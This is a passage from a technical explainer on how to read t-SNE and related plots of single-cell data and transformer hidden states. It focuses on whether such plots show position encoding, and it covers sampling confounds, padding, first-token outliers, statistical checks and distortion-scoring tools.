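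The two sets of numbers are compatible. Both show that t-SNE loses most of a cell's exact neighbours, and the second also shows that the replacements are usually cells of the same type. That is enough to recognise cell types but not to study relations between individual cells. The elephant argument fails on this evidence, but Lause and colleagues say they address only that argument, so their result doesn't affect the findings on merged datasets.

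Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouette score was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, which bears on the impostor theorem. They take this as a sign that distances between cells are unreliable in so many dimensions, and that it may be undesirable to preserve them. Bergam and colleagues would call the same gap exaggeration. Dropping the large part that all the distances have in common is appropriate if that part is noise, but if it reflects real variation among the cells, the plot makes the types look more distinct than they are. We can't tell which is the case from the plot alone.

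Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, argue that nearest-neighbour overlap is a poor measure of how well a method preserves structure. Using a graph-based measure, they find that t-SNE and UMAP preserve structure well and arbitrary shapes do not. They have presented this only in a conference abstract, so it carries less weight than the two papers.

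Both sides agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances and that nobody should use their coordinates for further calculations. They disagree about using the plots to explore data. Lause and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test in the original data, while Chari and Pachter would replace such plots with analyses aimed at a specific question.

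The review by de Bodt and colleagues, which shares an author with Lause and colleagues, also supports using t-SNE for exploration. In its comparison of six methods on four datasets, t-SNE kept the most near neighbours, while PCA and a method designed to preserve distances did best on overall layout. An example from brain development shows that t-SNE can hide gradual change. The data covered 20,300 cells from tissue grown for up to 120 days. Methods suited to continuous data arranged the cells by stage of development, but t-SNE drew separate clusters and did not show the progression.

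## How should a t-SNE plot of hidden states be read for position?

Tokens from the same text share context, so their hidden states can be similar for reasons unrelated to a position code. This problem mostly doesn't arise with single cells. When the colours in a t-SNE plot change smoothly from position 1 to position 100, neighbouring points may be successive tokens of one text or tokens at the same position in different texts. Only the second case suggests a position code that holds across texts.

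### One text draws a thread

A t-SNE plot of a single text will often show the tokens in order along a curve. With a causal mask, the states at tokens 40 and 41 are computed from nearly the same words, so they tend to be similar. Zuo and colleagues found this similarity even in untrained networks, so t-SNE could produce an ordered curve without any learning. The curve also doesn't show whether the state at token 40 of one text resembles the state at token 40 of another.

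The opposite error is also possible. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a position part and a text part. The position part moves 0.1 along the same straight line with every token, in every text. The text part has length 1, stays the same throughout a text, and is at right angles to the line and to the text parts of all other texts. The squared distance between two tokens whose positions differ by $d$ is then

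$$0.01\,d^2 \ \text{ in the same text}, \qquad 2 + 0.01\,d^2 \ \text{ in different texts.}$$

Tokens 14 places apart in one text have a squared distance of 1.96, which is below 2. A token in the middle of a text is therefore closer to 28 tokens in its own text than to any token in another text. With ten texts of 100 tokens and a t-SNE perplexity of 30, about nine tenths of the token's neighbour probability falls on other tokens in the same text. The t-SNE plot will tend to show ten separate threads, even though the position code is identical in all ten texts and a linear probe could read it perfectly.

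### The sample decides the picture

Each of the following samples has 1,000 points, but the neighbours available to t-SNE differ greatly between samples. The last column assumes that all texts share a position code that is stronger than the differences between texts.

| Sample | Others at the same position | Others from the same text | Likely picture at a t-SNE perplexity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
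| 1 text, 1,000 positions | 0 | 999 | One thread, with or without a shared code |
| 10 texts, 100 positions | 9 | 99 | A band with the positions in order |
| 200 texts, 5 positions | 199 | 4 | Five clusters, if the positions are far enough apart |
| 1,000 texts, one token from each, 100 positions | 9 | 0 | A band with the positions in order |

In the second sample, each token shares its position with only nine others. A t-SNE perplexity of 30 sets the effective number of neighbours to about 30, and those nine plus the 20 tokens one place before or after make 29. Even with a perfect position code, t-SNE would therefore link each position to the next and would not be expected to draw 100 separate clusters, so the absence of such clusters is not evidence against a position code.

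With 200 texts and five positions, separate clusters can form, depending on which positions the researcher picks. In the invented network, if the positions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a token's squared distance is 2 to tokens at the same position in other texts and 4 to the nearest token in its own text, so the points group by position. If the positions are 10 to 14, the other four tokens from the same text are all within a squared distance of 0.16, so the nearest neighbours share a text instead. The network encodes position along the same straight line in both cases, so gaps between clusters at widely spaced positions may only reflect the positions the researcher left out.

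Taking one token from each text removes the threads. Every pair of points then comes from different texts, so the text parts add 2 to every squared distance. As the proof about impostor datasets showed, adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's neighbour probabilities, so they are the same as if the texts did not differ. In real data some texts are more alike than others, so the cancellation is only partial. This design still gives the plot its best chance of showing a shared code, but it requires running the network on many more texts.

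### Words, shared openings and padding

A token's identity often affects its hidden state more than its position does. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a network whose vectors have only two entries, so they can be plotted without dimensionality reduction. Its inputs are the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, at eight positions. Adding the position vectors turns each token into a vertical column of eight points. The position vectors cover a smaller range than the token vectors, so the large-scale layout still separates even numbers, odd numbers and the plus sign, while position orders the points within each column.

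A t-SNE plot of a larger model could have the same structure at its input, and someone looking for one big gradient would miss many small ones. Plotting a single common word, such as "the", at many positions in many texts can help. Colouring the full plot by word as well as by position also helps, since a cluster of high positions may contain only full stops.

A shared opening can be enough to create position clusters in a t-SNE plot. Under a causal mask, texts that begin with the same 12 tokens have identical hidden states at those 12 positions. With 200 such texts, each of these positions contributes 200 identical points, and t-SNE draws tight clusters that sort perfectly by position. The problem matters most in experiments that use a prompt template. To avoid it, the researcher can delete everything before the texts diverge, or start each text at a random place in its document, as for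 a probe.

Padding can also make the plot misleading about position. Software that processes several texts together often pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If a 60-token text is padded to 100 tokens on the right, its last 40 states belong to padding and may form a cluster that contains only high positions. Some software pads on the left instead, which puts the text's first real token in column 41, so colouring the points by column would give that token the wrong position.

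### The first token

In many models, the first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than any other token's. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* tested this by giving GPT-2 and LLaMa every token in their vocabularies, one at a time, as the first token. In LLaMa, the great majority of tokens, not only the start-of-text token, produced hidden states with very large norms.

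A few vectors of this kind can dominate a PCA plot. If the first token's state is 14 times as long as the others, roughly the ratio Ruscio and colleagues found in a small Llama model, it accounts for two thirds of the total squared length in a text of 100 tokens. The PCA in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* does not subtract the mean, so the leading component would point mostly in the direction of that one state. The researchers often left out the first token for this reason, but in their plots of sequence position they kept it and scaled every state to length 1. This scaling also discards any position information in the lengths.

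t-SNE can hide the same token, because it pulls outliers towards the other points, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* showed. If the sample contains one text, the first token has no partners and may end up among the ordinary tokens. With 200 texts that begin with the same start-of-text token, there are 200 identical first states, and t-SNE will draw them as a tight cluster. Its distance from the other points has little meaning, and the cluster reveals nothing about positions 2 to 100.

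*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* avoided the problem in its UMAP plots by using cosine distance. A t-SNE user can do the same, or run t-SNE with and without the first token to see whether the rest of the plot changes.

### Plots of averages

Several well-known plots of position show averages rather than the states of single tokens. In *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, Lu and Guo (2023) trained a small Portuguese-to-English translation model with 128-dimensional hidden states. They averaged the encoder's output at each position over 1,000 random sentences and applied PCA. The averages formed a helix, with most of the variance in three components. The sine-and-cosine encodings fed into the model formed an arch, with their variance spread over many more components.

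A plot of averaged states has one point per position. It would look the same whether the individual states lay close to their average or far from it, so it can't show that states from different texts are neighbours. Since sentences differ in length, the averages at later positions probably also come from fewer and longer sentences. PCA can produce both arches and twisted curves from smooth data, as it did with the thermometer code. Running t-SNE on the averages would not help, because each position would again have only one point and the plot could show little more than a thread of points.

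*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* also averages over texts, and its position plots average over layers too. This makes the curves clearer but hides the layer at which they appear or fade. The researchers leave open what causes the pattern in LLaMa. It could come from RoPE, or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows. The model size is worth checking before repeating the GPT-2 plots, because the paper names GPT-2 Large but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 Small.

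### Two published t-SNE plots

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, plotted 400 hidden states from each of four kinds of recurrent network. They counted about 11, 9 and 9 clusters in three of the plots and concluded that the states of gated networks tend to cluster. Neither the caption nor the discussion of the plots gives a t-SNE perplexity.

The number 400 matches the test set for one of their tasks, in which the network had to recognise the string 0110 among strings of four bits. There were 100 test strings, which makes 400 states. If these are the plotted points, most of them must coincide. A recurrent state depends only on the bits read so far, and there are only

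$$2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30$$

possible beginnings. About 50 points would show the state after a first 0, and about 50 more the state after a first 1. Any network of this kind, trained or not, would produce at most 30 distinct points and therefore clumps. Each beginning also has a fixed length, so colouring the points by position would make most clumps a single colour. Hou and Zhou counted fewer than 30 clusters, so either the networks or t-SNE brought some beginnings together, and the plot can't show which.

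Their stronger evidence does not depend on t-SNE. They grouped the original states with k-means, a standard clustering method, and turned the groups into a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads. For the network with a single gate, the automaton needed six clusters, on average over five training runs, to classify every string correctly.

In a second version, Hou and Zhou added one entry per sequence to the state vectors and recorded each state's step number in its own sequence's entry. This adds 1 to the squared distance between successive steps of one sequence, but 32 to the squared distance between the fourth steps of two different sequences. The added entries therefore make each sequence more likely to appear as a thread in the plot. Clusters from this version cannot count as evidence about position, because the researchers supplied the step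 number.

A more careful example comes from *Spatial Induction Heads*, in which Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a local rule. In the case they plotted, a cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells, each 0 or 1, so there are eight possible patterns. They collected states from 6,000 test runs at five stages of the network, keeping 800 per pattern at each stage, half followed by a 0 and half by a 1. For each stage, they used PCA to reduce the states from 128 entries to 50, then ran t-SNE for 1,000 steps with a perplexity of 30, PCA initialisation and a fixed random seed.

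The states clustered by pattern after the first layer's feed-forward network, and by the next cell's value after the second layer's attention. Each point shared its pattern with 799 others, enough for t-SNE to form such clusters. Kazemian and colleagues describe the plots as qualitative and warn that a lack of clear clusters does not mean the information is missing. To judge whether it is present, they rely on linear probes, which they tested on rules that the probes had not seen. When they blocked attention to the cells that matter in their theory, accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

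Each plot is reported for only one seed and one perplexity, so the plots alone don't show how stable the clusters are. The colours mark patterns and output values, not positions. But the design would suit a plot coloured by position well, because it has 800 states for each of a few positions, and the states at each position come from different runs.

### Checking a pattern

If a t-SNE plot of 200 texts seems to show position, the easiest check is to repeat it with several random seeds and at perplexities such as 10, 30 and 100, and to compare it with a PCA plot. A pattern that persists across these plots is unlikely to be an accident of t-SNE's optimization. It may still come from shared openings or context, since neither depends on the settings.

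The next step is to shuffle the position labels within each text and recolour the same points, without running t-SNE again. If a colleague can't tell the true colouring from several shuffled ones, the gradient was probably imagined. However, shuffling also destroys the order along each thread, so even a plot made entirely of separate threads would pass this check.

It also helps to plot hidden states from an untrained copy of the network. As with probes, the architecture alone can produce a position pattern, so the comparison is most useful when the two plots differ.

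The decisive measurement leaves the plot behind. For each token, find its nearest neighbour in the original hidden states, allowing only tokens from other texts, and record how far apart the two positions are. If every text has 100 positions and neighbours are random, the chance of landing within two positions is

$$\frac{100 + 2\cdot 99 + 2\cdot 98}{100^2} = 4.94\%.$$

A rate of 40% would be strong evidence that states at similar positions resemble each other across texts. In the invented network with ten threads, every token's nearest neighbour in another text is at exactly the same position, so this test detects the position code that is hard to see in the plot.

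Successes in this test come in runs. If token 40 of one text has its nearest neighbour near token 40 of another, token 41 probably does too, even when the match is a coincidence. Fully shuffling the labels breaks up these runs, which makes chance results look less variable than they are. Rotating each text's labels by a random amount preserves the runs. For example, position 1 becomes 38, position 2 becomes 39, and the last positions wrap round to the start. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a fairer range for chance results.

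Words alone can still produce a high rate, because the nearest neighbour of "Dear" may be "Dear" in another letter. To check for this, the researcher can require the neighbour to be a different word, or repeat the measurement on the word vectors alone. A low rate does not rule out position. If content accounts for nearly all the distance between states, as in the network that stores the index in one of 512 entries, the rate will be close to chance even though the states encode position. The last step is therefore to test a probe on held-out texts, with the controls that any position probe needs.

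### Tools that score a plot

Biologists have built software called scDEED to find the unreliable parts of t-SNE and UMAP plots, and it works on hidden states too. It gives each point a reliability score (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024, *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*). To do this, scDEED lists the point's distances in the plot to its nearest neighbours in the original data, ordered by their closeness in that data. It then lists the point's distances in the plot to its nearest neighbours there, ordered by their closeness in the plot. The score is the correlation between the two lists, each of which includes half of all the points by default.

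Suppose a point's three nearest neighbours in the original space, listed from closest to farthest, lie at distances of 9, 1 and 2 in the plot, while the three nearest points in the plot lie at 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between the two lists is −0.80, because t-SNE has moved the closest neighbour far away. If t-SNE had kept the same neighbours in the same order, both lists would be 1, 2 and 3, and the correlation would be 1.

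scDEED estimates the scores expected by chance by shuffling each gene's measured values among the cells, making a new plot and recomputing the scores. For hidden states, the equivalent is to shuffle the values of each vector entry among the tokens. scDEED classifies a point as dubious if its real score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th percentile.

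Xia and colleagues applied this to 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. At the original t-SNE perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the points were dubious. Of the values they tried, 230 gave the lowest share, 0.51%. At that setting, one type of nerve cell that had appeared as two clusters formed a single cluster, and the cells' gene activity supported the merger.

This gain may not carry over to position. In a sample of ten texts with 100 positions each, a t-SNE perplexity of 230 would give each token a neighborhood of about 11 positions on either side, even if all the texts encoded position perfectly and in the same way. That could work for showing a broad gradient, but it would blur differences between nearby positions.

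*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a package, `distortions`, that draws an ellipse at each point of the plot to show the distortion there. A circle means that the plot stretches distances equally in all directions at that point, and a larger ellipse means that it stretches them more. On a thread of tokens, ellipses of different sizes would mean that equal lengths of thread don't represent equal changes in the hidden state.

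The package also flags neighbourhoods that the plot has split. It groups pairs of neighbours by their original distance and flags a point if too many of its neighbours have plot distances that are unusual for their group. This is useful when a thread breaks between, say, positions 60 and 61. If the two ends are close neighbours in the original data, t-SNE created the break.

Sankaran and colleagues compared t-SNE perplexities of 80 and 500 on 2,000 of the Hydra cells. At 80, the torn neighbourhoods lay in the gaps between clusters, which suggests that some of the changes between cell types are gradual. At 500, the plot showed those transitions better but placed some neighbours at opposite edges. Neither setting was better everywhere, which is a reason not to trust a single "best" perplexity. There is no fixed rule for the thresholds that flag a tear, so the user has to choose them.

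An earlier tool, *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020), lets the user draw a line along a shape in the plot and see which of the original dimensions rise or fall along it. A line drawn along a thread of tokens would show which entries of the hidden state change steadily through the text. The paper did not address false clusters in random data.

All three tools compare the plot with the data behind it. A thread of points from one text can score well on every measure, because the hidden states of successive tokens are neighbours in the original space. None of them can detect a shared opening, a padding token or a sample with too few texts.

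### What each observation supports

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One text forms an ordered thread | Successive tokens have similar states | Whether other texts use the same code |
| Each text forms its own thread | Texts differ more than nearby positions do | Whether the texts share a position code |
| Many texts form one ordered band | States at similar positions are neighbours across texts | Whether words or shared openings cause it |
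| Widely spaced positions form separate clusters | Those positions differ across texts | Whether the code is continuous between them |
| Only the first token stands apart | The first token is unusual | Whether later positions differ |
| No pattern by position | Position has little effect on which points are neighbours in this plot | Whether a probe can recover position |
| An untrained network gives the same pattern | The architecture can produce it | What training adds |
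| Nearest neighbours in other texts have similar positions far more often than chance | The pattern exists in the hidden states, not only in the plot | Whether words explain it |
| A probe succeeds on new texts and beats a words-only baseline | Position is decodable | Whether the model uses it |
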